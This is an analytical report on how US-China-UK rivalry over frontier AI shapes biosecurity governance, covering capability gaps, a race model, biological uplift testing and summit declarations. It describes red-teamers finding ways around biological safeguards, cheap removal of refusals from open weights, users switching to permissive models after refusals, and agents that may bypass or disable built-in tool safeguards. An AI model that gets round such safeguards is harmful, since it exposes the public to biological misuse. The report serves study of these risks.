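# Competition between the United States, the United Kingdom and China over frontier AI, and what it means for biosecurity governance

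## Why competition over AI affects protection against biological harm

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Britain builds few, but its government runs one of the world's strongest institutes for testing them. The abilities that make these models useful in medicine and research could also help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. An epidemic that began this way would cross borders, so all three countries have an interest in biosecurity, which covers measures against the deliberate misuse of biology (biosafety covers accidents). But they are also competitors, and a government that expects AI to determine its wealth and military power is slow to restrain its own developers, tell a rival what their models can do or let foreigners inspect them. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold government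 talks on AI and to open a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Whether all three countries could go further and monitor biological risk together depends a good deal on what each thinks it would lose by restraining its developers.

### The three states in 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and one from Britain. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the count is not exhaustive. The British figure also depends on how one classifies Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. In its tally by organisation, Stanford HAI attributes DeepMind's work to Google, while Epoch AI lists DeepMind's Gemini models under both countries. The difference in funding is clearer. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford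 HAI, whereas British public contracts for AI totalled $1.6 billion from 2013 to 2024, the largest total in Europe.

Chinese models trail American ones by months rather than years, though the estimated gap depends on who measures it and what they test. Since 2023 the top model on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, has always been American. Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average, ranging from four to fourteen. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In cyber tasks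 it matched an American model from February.

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that Z.ai published its trained parameters. Anyone can run and alter it, and Z.ai cannot recall it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, also tested its cyber skills and placed it four to seven months behind the best closed models. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind. Across all abilities, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. It is less clear that the gap is still closing, because Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

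Political accounts of the same gap are more dramatic. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in November that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. The main example in the chairmen's foreword is a Chinese open-weight model that, by an American developer's account, builds cyber exploits about as well as an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That lead is only slightly shorter than six months, and the committees were arguing for action against Chinese models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test used, because the gap varies widely between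 tests. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 95.5 on a set of graduate-level science questions, but at 41.7 and 78.0 on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language.

These figures give a rough idea of how long a dangerous ability might stay behind an American company's safeguards before it became available to everyone in an open-weight model, though none of them measures skill with pathogens. If biology follows the general trend, which nobody has shown, the delay would be between four and eight months.

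The United States and China have somewhat different goals for AI. Kyle Chan, testifying to the House select committee in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery and government services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across most mental work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry. The industries also differ in structure. Mehran Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China.

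Britain's influence comes from testing. Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that the government committed £100 million over two years when it founded AISI in 2023, and estimates that major developers spend more than that in a week. AISI still gives Britain a role that few other governments have. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared one week after the Chinese company Moonshot released that model, and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing its weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The joint assessment tested only cyber skills, not biological ones.

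### Two routes from AI to biological risk

General AI models could enable more people to cause an outbreak. They would need to obtain a pathogen, grow it and spread it, and each stage involves practical problems that textbooks and papers seldom explain. Skilled laboratory workers learn how to solve these problems from colleagues. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it failed when it tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. A patient expert tutor might have helped, and a frontier model is close to that for many subjects. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person achieves on a task with an AI model than with other resources such as web search, and American and British testers try to measure it.

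Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, with uneven results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct. Refusal training offers little protection once a model's weights are public, because users can retrain the model to answer. The House Homeland Security Committee says removing safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

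Specialised design tools raise a different worry. They are trained on protein or genetic sequences, and scientists use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to propose new ones. A vaccine researcher might ask for a protein that provokes a stronger immune response, while an expert with bad intentions might look for changes that make a pathogen more harmful than anything found in nature. These tools do little for beginners, who could not judge the output or use it in a laboratory. In 2023 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished general models, which mainly increase the number of people who might succeed, from design tools, which mainly increase the damage a few experts could do. That distinction is now less clear, because a general model working as an agent can operate design software for someone who never learned to use it.

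Competition affects general models more directly than biological design tools, because the leading companies are racing to release general models. Many design tools come from universities and small firms that publish their work out of scientific habit, and an agreement among frontier developers would not cover them.

### Non-state actors and state weapons programmes

The United States, the United Kingdom and China have similar interests in preventing biological attacks by non-state actors, which are people or groups, such as terrorist organisations, that do not act for a government. None of the three gains if a cult or a lone attacker starts an epidemic, and none could count on the epidemic staying in a rival's territory. A British official who learned that a Chinese model had given a terrorist usable help with such an attack would want Beijing to know, and a Chinese official ought to want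 London to know if a British model did the same.

The United States, the United Kingdom and China are divided over state biological weapons programmes. All three have joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has banned such weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. American officials have publicly doubted China's compliance, and Chinese officials have made accusations about American laboratories. AI adds to the suspicion. Some argue, for example, that superiority in AI could change how a rival's planners think about biological weapons.

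Governments working together against terrorists would want to tell each other which models give dangerous help, which pathogens worry them most and where their defences are weak. The same information would be useful to a weapons programme targeting one of those countries. An official who completely trusts the other side on terrorism may therefore still refuse, perhaps rightly, to share a test result.

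### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the wider pattern a security dilemma. One state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both may end up less safe though neither meant to attack. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the best-known analysis, argues that the dilemma is more severe when attack has the advantage over defence and when outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones, and most severe when both are true.

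Biology comes close to that worst case. A pathogen can spread faster than a government can make and distribute a vaccine, and a laboratory studying how a virus evades immunity might be working on either a vaccine or a weapon. Contagious weapons are unattractive to most states, though, because an epidemic can return to the country that started it. Frontier AI also makes it hard to tell defensive work from offensive work, because whoever holds the weights of a model that is good at biology can use it for either.

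The United States and China already see threats in policies that the other defends. American officials describe their controls on chip exports as protection, while Chinese officials see an attempt to hold their country back. China's leaders promote open-weight models as a contribution to the world, while the House Homeland Security Committee describes a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. According to Chatham House, both powers are pursuing AGI or "superintelligence" as an advantage that rivals could not match, which makes losing look like a threat to survival. This is hard to reconcile with Chan's account of Chinese aims. But a security dilemma may require only that one country believes the other is racing for AGI.

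Some analysts accept all this and conclude that the United States should try to win. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that near-equal capabilities are themselves dangerous because an uncooperative China would draw both countries into a race to the bottom on safety. It recommends "decisive technical superiority", since the race is under way whether or not anyone wants it. Even so, it rates the chance of cooperation on catastrophic risks as "medium-low", higher than for any other field it examines. But a lead of four to eight months is hardly decisive, and if Jervis's analysis is right, a declared drive for superiority would push Beijing to race harder.

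### A simple race model

A simple game-theory model shows when such a race leads to carelessness. Two states each have a new model ready and must choose simultaneously whether to release it now or wait until safeguards are in place. If only one releases, it gains an advantage worth G and its rival loses G. If both release, the advantages cancel. Each release without safeguards also adds a probability p of a catastrophe, such as an epidemic started by terrorists, that would cause each state a loss of L. If both release, the probability is roughly 2p.

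The table shows what a state can expect in each case, first in symbols and then with G = 10 and L = 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real values.

| Outcome for one state | Expected result | p = 0.5% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It releases alone | G − pL | +5 | −10 |
| Only its rival releases | −G − pL | −15 | −30 |
| Both release | −2pL | −10 | −40 |

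If the rival holds back, releasing yields G − pL and holding back yields zero, so releasing is better by G − pL. If the rival releases, releasing yields −2pL and holding back yields −G − pL, so the difference is again G − pL. Whenever pL is smaller than G, a state therefore does better by releasing, whatever it expects its rival to do. Both release and each expects to lose 2pL, though neither would have lost anything if both had held back. When pL is larger than G, both hold back without needing an agreement.

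With these numbers, the threshold is p = 1%. At 0.5%, both states release and each expects to lose about 10, while at 2% both hold back and lose nothing. The more dangerous technology leads to the better outcome because the risk is high enough for each state to hold back out of self-interest. The threshold also rises with the prize. If both governments thought that AGI was at stake and put G at 100, they would release at any p below 10%, and at p = 5% each would expect to lose about 100.

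States that estimate p differently will choose differently. If one government puts p at 0.5% and the other at 2%, the first releases and the second holds back. By its own estimate, the cautious state now expects to lose 30, of which 10 is lost advantage and 20 is risk. Releasing too would raise its expected loss to 40. If the cautious state is right about p, the bold state has also made a mistake, and should expect to lose 10 rather than gain 5.

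In this model, a state is always better off when its rival holds back, so it has a motive to exaggerate the danger whatever it privately believes, and its rival has good reason to discount its warnings. Evidence that both states can examine would help persuade the bold state. Such evidence is hard to supply in biology because the detailed results of a risk test are an information hazard, which means they could themselves help someone cause harm. For example, CAISI keeps its biological questions private, for sensible reasons, so a sceptic in Beijing cannot repeat the test behind its finding about GLM-5.2.

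In the model, an unverified promise to hold back is also unreliable below the threshold. At p = 0.5%, a state that breaks its promise and releases gains 5, while the state that trusted it loses 15. Each state can work out that the other has this incentive. Verification, which means checking by agreed means that a party keeps a commitment, can remove the incentive. Suppose a check catches a breach with probability q, early enough for the betrayed state to release as well and cancel the advantage. A state that cheats then has an expected payoff of 5 − 15q, which is negative once q exceeds one third. A check can therefore miss many breaches and still deter cheating, provided it catches the others quickly.

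It is unclear whether either power would accept one. Chatham House argues that China cannot agree to give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. Haydn Belfield (2024) was more hopeful in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which sketched an international agency that would start with shared model tests and work up to trial inspections of data centres. The idea relied on frontier training being so expensive and visible that inspectors could concentrate on five to ten companies. The task looks bigger with the dozens of capable Chinese developers that Gul describes.

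The model omits several things. It treats each state as a single player, although private developers make many of the decisions. A company weighs its own profit against its own losses, and the most it could lose in an epidemic is everything it has, which is far less than the country would lose. The risk also grows with the number of unsafe releases. If each carries a 0.5% risk, twenty carry a combined risk of nearly 10%.

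The model also leaves out third countries. Most of the world would share the loss without any say in the release, and neither player counts that harm. Britain is largely in this position. It can do little to change G, but its testers may be able to change what others believe about p.

Real states also choose more than once. Two governments that expect to face the same choice again can respond to a breach in the next round, and at p = 0.5% a single gain of 5 looks small compared with a loss of 10 in every later round. Repetition can therefore sustain restraint without a treaty, unless one side believes that a single release could decide the contest permanently.

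Finally, the choice is seldom all or nothing. A developer can keep the weights private, give the strongest version only to vetted laboratories, or release a model trained without hazardous virology data. These steps may lower p a lot while giving up little of G, and a government might accept them from its companies even when it would refuse to delay a model.

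## How the United States and Britain test AI models for biological risk

Tests measure narrow outcomes, such as how many virology questions a model answers correctly or whether students who use it can grow human cells. They don't measure the chance that a model will lead to an epidemic, so someone has to judge what the results mean for an attacker. Two governments could accept the same score and still disagree widely about the risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, offers a framework for making that judgement by combining test results with historical cases and expert forecasts.

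### From written questions to laboratory work

Testing usually begins with written questions, because they are cheap and a computer can mark many of the answers. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in work with viruses. In results reported in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 44 percent. These tests make it easy to compare models. But the question writer has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in technical language, and a beginner looking at a dish of dead cells may not be able to do either.

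In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get the model to help with a dangerous project, then judge how much it would have helped. Ideally, they test both a version without refusal training or filters and the version that the public will use. The first shows what the model can do and what someone who stole and altered the weights might get from it. The second shows how well the safeguards hold. Red-teamers can find problems that no exam covers, but the results depend heavily on who they are and how long they have, so a more patient group might find problems even if they find none.

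In newer tests, called agent tasks, the tester gives the model biological software and a goal, and the model has to choose the tools, run them and interpret the output. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, recommends testing models and tools together, because the combination may have abilities that neither shows alone. It also recommends testing whether an agent can rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. Work by the research organisation RAND, cited by the Forum, suggests that agents can already do the first steps of selecting and operating such tools, and that they may bypass or disable safeguards built into them.

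In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on predicting function from biological sequences. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the company's findings, the model's average result was better than that of three quarters of leading American specialists in machine learning for biology, but it did not consistently match the top tenth. Many designs that look promising on a computer fail in a cell, so a good result there does not guarantee a working organism.

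In an uplift trial, researchers give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare how they do. In the cheaper version, participants write a plan and experts grade it. In the more expensive version, they carry out the work in a laboratory. This is the only one of these tests that shows whether beginners can turn advice into results, but it takes months and needs many participants, so a developer can hardly repeat it for every release.

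Developers combine these methods. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with expert red-teaming, automated tasks and two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. A year earlier, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company also tested whether that model could help someone evade DNA suppliers' checks on orders. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help, and released it with stricter safeguards.

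### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. An outside statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received safety training and four hours of practice using AI models, but nobody taught them how to do the experiments.

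The five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus used in gene therapy and measured RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was the share of people who completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

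Hardly anyone managed it. Four people succeeded with AI and five without.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% confidence interval 0.24–2.62 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059, just short of significance |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025, significant |
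| Estimated effect on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 | 95% credible interval 0.74–2.62 |

The first interval is so wide that the data are consistent with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result showed no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

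The other measures suggest a small benefit from AI. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than people without it, and more of them got through at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The last row of the table comes from a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. In that model, the probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind is about 86 percent. If someone had a 5 percent chance of succeeding at such a task without AI, AI would raise it to about 7 percent on the central estimate and 13 percent at the top of the interval. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

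The available models included o3, which had scored twice the virologists' average on the written test. The participants' records suggest some reasons why access to it did not help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners would have struggled to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. During the study, belief in AI's usefulness fell among participants using it and rose among those without it. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

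Several things were also easier in the trial than they would be for an attacker. The laboratory was ready, the materials were in stock and each task was separate, whereas a terrorist would have to obtain supplies and connect the steps without being noticed. But a determined group could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, helped fund the study and had a seat on the board that cleared it for publication, though Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design.

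### Why newer models may do better

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and this kind of delay is common. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 meeting of more than fifty experts, where one participant pointed out that research shaping policy that year had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They mention newer specialised systems that make far fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols, and they expect users to become more skilled.

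More than half of the beginners in the trial grew cells without AI or a teacher, although the task was thought to depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn from a colleague at the bench. Biosecurity experts have often taken reassurance from the need for such skill. The beginners found assembling DNA much harder, and the AI group struggled with it partly because the models made mistakes in sequence analysis. Sequence analysis is largely computer work, and models have improved at it quickly. If wrong sequences were what held people back, a 2026 model might help them considerably more. If the difficulty was in the physical handling, it might not. Another trial would be needed to find out.

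Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their cases, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, shows that a motivated amateur can do more than experts expect. But living cells and viruses are less predictable than chemicals, and over 90 percent of the beginners in the Boston trial did not complete the core tasks even with a stocked laboratory.

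AISI's results are more worrying, though they concern an earlier stage of the work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI found that beginners with AI were nearly five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. Beginners need such a plan to start, but having one is far from having made a virus. The two findings are compatible if AI helps more with planning than with carrying out the plan. AISI also reported progress on safeguards. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

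Developers have to decide how to release a model without waiting for a perfect trial, so they set capability thresholds in advance. They apply stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, or once they can no longer show that it has not. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background in making a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. OpenAI's framework similarly distinguishes help with known threats from help with new ones. In July 2025, as a precaution, the company began treating ChatGPT Agent as having reached the lower level.

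Anthropic reached the same conclusion about each model in 2026, but with varying confidence. In June it placed Claude Mythos 5 above the lower threshold and below the higher one, CB-2, which it called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 in the same range. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and in November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Vetted organisations can use Mythos directly, while the public gets a more heavily guarded version called Fable. Anthropic acknowledges on the *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page that models at this level could help someone create dangerous weapons.

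These decisions rest on judgement more than the word "threshold" suggests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, criticises Anthropic's dependence on tests that need a lot of expert labour. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for the higher threshold dated from May, two major releases earlier. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. Another problem is that a company is grading its own product while competitors release theirs. Anthropic also applies strong biological safeguards below the higher threshold, which makes the decision less consequential. A government that wanted an independent answer would have to run its own tests.

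### Misuse that Anthropic has reported

Tests show what a model could do for an attacker, and company records can show what people have tried. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biological cases. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform. The company withheld most technical details and the names of the institutions and countries. It does not allege that the scientists meant harm.

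The five cases involve working researchers, several with state support, who accessed Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it. None resembles a terrorist plot. Two concerned work that could make viruses more dangerous, one how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and two toxins and venoms. All of this work could have had medical uses. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports the same point from a Google DeepMind researcher, who said that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help create a bioweapon.

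Anthropic's safeguards worked unevenly. In the first case, its filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work planned at a military institute. The company then discovered that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists and closed the accounts. The operator returned within days and began using a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude refused. In the second case, the filters on stronger models limited a researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In the third, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The filter did not stop it because the proposal described weakening a virus. The filter also did little to hinder the toxin work, because Anthropic had built it to keep beginners away from known weapons that could kill on a large scale.

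The first case is a smaller version of the race described earlier. One developer's refusal achieves little if the user can quickly get the answer from a rival, and the developer that refused loses the customer.

The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* described these cases as "potential plots", which is stronger than the evidence supports. Anthropic said in its report that it could not determine whether the research was legitimate. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concluded that filters alone cannot separate good from bad intent in advanced biology, and that developers should offer their models' strongest biological capabilities only to users they have vetted. That policy would suit Anthropic,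 which already runs such a programme, but the toxin cases do support the argument.

Several of the users were doing state-supported research, which is awkward for relations between the three governments. A government that received the full case files would learn which foreign institutes an American company was watching and how it had found them.

### How AISI and CAISI gain access to models

Anyone can test a published open-weight model, but AISI and CAISI need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before its release. They have obtained it mainly through voluntary agreements, since few laws require developers to submit a model for testing. The American institute signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, covering major models before and after release. The developer usually keeps the weights and lets the testers access the model on its own servers. The institute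 runs its tests, often within a few weeks, and reports its findings to the company, which decides whether to change or delay the product.

What testers can learn depends on what the company lets them see. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given AISI versions of its models without the usual refusals, early versions of its biological safeguards and the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, which OpenAI used to strengthen its filters. An outsider with an ordinary account would have found some of these weaknesses, but more slowly and without knowing which safeguard had failed. Google DeepMind (2026) lists more than 15 partnerships over a year with government bodies, biosecurity organisations and research groups, covering early detection of outbreaks as well as misuse.

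The US and UK AI safety institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024 and a second, of OpenAI's o1, in December. Both covered biology, cyber skills and software development. For biology, the testers asked the models written questions about research tasks and also tested them with specialised software. Working together let each institute check the other's methods and meant the companies didn't have to explain the same model to each institute separately.

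Both institutes then changed their names and their emphasis. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. It remained the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, with priority for demonstrable risks such as biological, chemical and cyber threats. It also took on assessing foreign AI systems and opposing what Washington regards as burdensome foreign regulation. Both mandates still cover biological risk, but CAISI's role in assessing China's models as a national competitor makes it a less natural partner for Beijing than its predecessor was.

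A technology agreement that the United States and Britain made in September 2025 included a partnership between the institutes, but the United States suspended work on the agreement that December during a trade dispute. The institutes still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills in 2026, so technical work evidently continued. A comparable public report on biology would require more caution than one on cyber, where testers can publish how many steps of a simulated attack a model completed.

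### Why convincing results are hard to share

In biological testing, unlike in most sciences, a thorough account of the method is an information hazard, and the more convincing the evidence is, the more useful it becomes to an attacker. If AISI found that a model gave real help with a dangerous pathogen and wanted a sceptical government to act, the government would ask which questions the testers had put, what the model had replied and how anyone knew that the replies were right. The questions list the obstacles an attacker has to get past, the replies explain how to do so, and the experts' comments confirm which replies would work.

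Leaving out the details of a test result helps only partly, because attackers can still learn which model to use from a statement that it failed its biological test. The developer of a closed model can repair the safeguards before anyone announces the result, but the developer of a released open-weight model can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

Researchers have found some ways to reduce the risks of running these tests and publishing the results. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one and asked a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security to approve publication. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting suggested publishing general findings and sharing sensitive details only with selected people through protected channels.

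Britain and the United States already have such channels. They have had a general agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 1961, and their officials can hold security clearances that the other country recognises. Neither country has a comparable arrangement with China. Signing one would not solve the problem, because secrecy rules stop a recipient from passing information on, while American officials who suspect China of keeping a weapons programme would worry about how China itself might use the information.

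A good deal could still pass between all three countries. The table gives a rough division.

| Type of finding | Could the three countries share it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods, such as trial design, sample sizes and marking rules | Yes, and much is already public | Developers may train models to do well on known tests |
| Pass or fail results against an agreed threshold | Often, once the developer has fixed any weakness | The other side cannot check the result |
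| General descriptions of safeguards | Yes | Descriptions do not prove that the safeguards work |
| Specific ways round a safeguard | Only with the developers affected, until they have fixed it | Anyone who learns the method can use it |
| Dangerous questions, the model's answers and experts' comments | No | They could help someone build a weapon |
| Pathogens of greatest concern and gaps in defence | No | They could guide a state weapons programme |

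AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, which a laboratory in Shanghai can download as easily as one in London. Developers also publish outlines of their protections. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists real-time filters, later monitoring, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security for the model weights. A Chinese company could copy these measures from the list without learning how to defeat them.

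The US and Chinese governments could share the results of harmless trials as well as documents. A Chinese university could repeat the Boston experiment with its own students, Chinese models and the same harmless virus, and both governments could examine all the data. This would give them common evidence about uplift, which their planned exchange of testing practice could otherwise lack. But it would be slow. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, which is about as long as Chinese models lag behind American ones. A repeat would also need many more participants to give a clear answer, because so few people finished the core tasks.

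The United States and China cannot check each other's pass or fail results equally well, because they have unequal access to each other's models. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model, remove its safeguards and measure what it can do without them, all without asking permission. Chinese testers cannot do the same with Mythos, because Anthropic keeps the weights and offers the model only to organisations it has vetted. If Washington announced that a model like Mythos had passed, Beijing could not check the result for itself.

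## What Washington, London and Beijing have signed and refused on AI safety

Governments issued declarations at all four main AI summits between 2023 and 2026. The United States, Britain and China endorsed the declarations from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and the latest, in New Delhi. China did not endorse the texts from the second, in Seoul, and the United States and Britain refused to endorse the one from the third, in Paris. None of these texts is legally binding, and only two mention biological risk.

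| Text | United States | United Kingdom | China | Biological risk named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Joined | Joined | Joined | Yes, as a risk in "biotechnology" |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | Joined | Joined | Absent | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Joined | Joined | Absent | Yes, as help with weapons |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Joined | No |
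| New Delhi, February 2026 | Joined | Joined | Joined | No |

### Bletchley and Seoul

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union said they were "especially concerned" about frontier risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. They accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, intentionally or not. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which might differ. In cautious language, they resolved to cooperate and encouraged developers to be open about how they measure dangerous abilities, but they set no deadline and named nobody to check compliance.

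A smaller group, without China, met on the summit's second day to discuss testing models before release. Four leading developers agreed to open their systems to such tests. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given AISI the promised access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. AISI had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2024, so the promise had some effect, but nobody could have enforced it.

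The word "biotechnology" in the Bletchley text is broad enough that a government could sign without accepting that AI might help a terrorist. The ministers who met in Seoul six months later were much more specific. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) includes a separate statement in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They cited the BWC and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every state to keep such weapons from non-state actors.

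China did not sign the ministers' statement, although it comes closer than any other summit text to the interest that Washington, London and Beijing share. Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and joined that day's safety discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). China's reasons for not signing are unclear. The ministers accepted a role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models developed in their countries, and they planned to cooperate through AI safety institutes, which China did not yet have. Either point may have made Beijing hesitate, although neither would have required it to admit a foreign tester.

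The missing signature makes little legal difference, because the Biological Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already bind China. It matters more politically, because a British official who wants to discuss AI-assisted bioterrorism with a Chinese counterpart cannot cite a summit text in which China acknowledges the problem in those terms.

The Seoul ministers also agreed to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risk would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris declaration contains no such thresholds.

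### The company commitments made in Seoul

Sixteen companies made their own commitments in Seoul. These are set out in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable and how it would stay below them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below a threshold.

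No government has promised as much at a summit. A company that kept its promise could lose a whole product generation to a competitor. But each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether its model has crossed them, and may change its approach if it explains why in public. The text refers to severe risks without naming biology. Companies are asked to align their thresholds with international agreements that their home governments have joined, which for American, British and Chinese companies would include the BWC.

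Under the transparency clause, companies may withhold details from the public if publication would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they should still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments. If Anthropic and Zhipu both complied fully, the US and Chinese governments would each learn more about their own country's models but nothing more about the other's, which limits the clause's value for joint monitoring.

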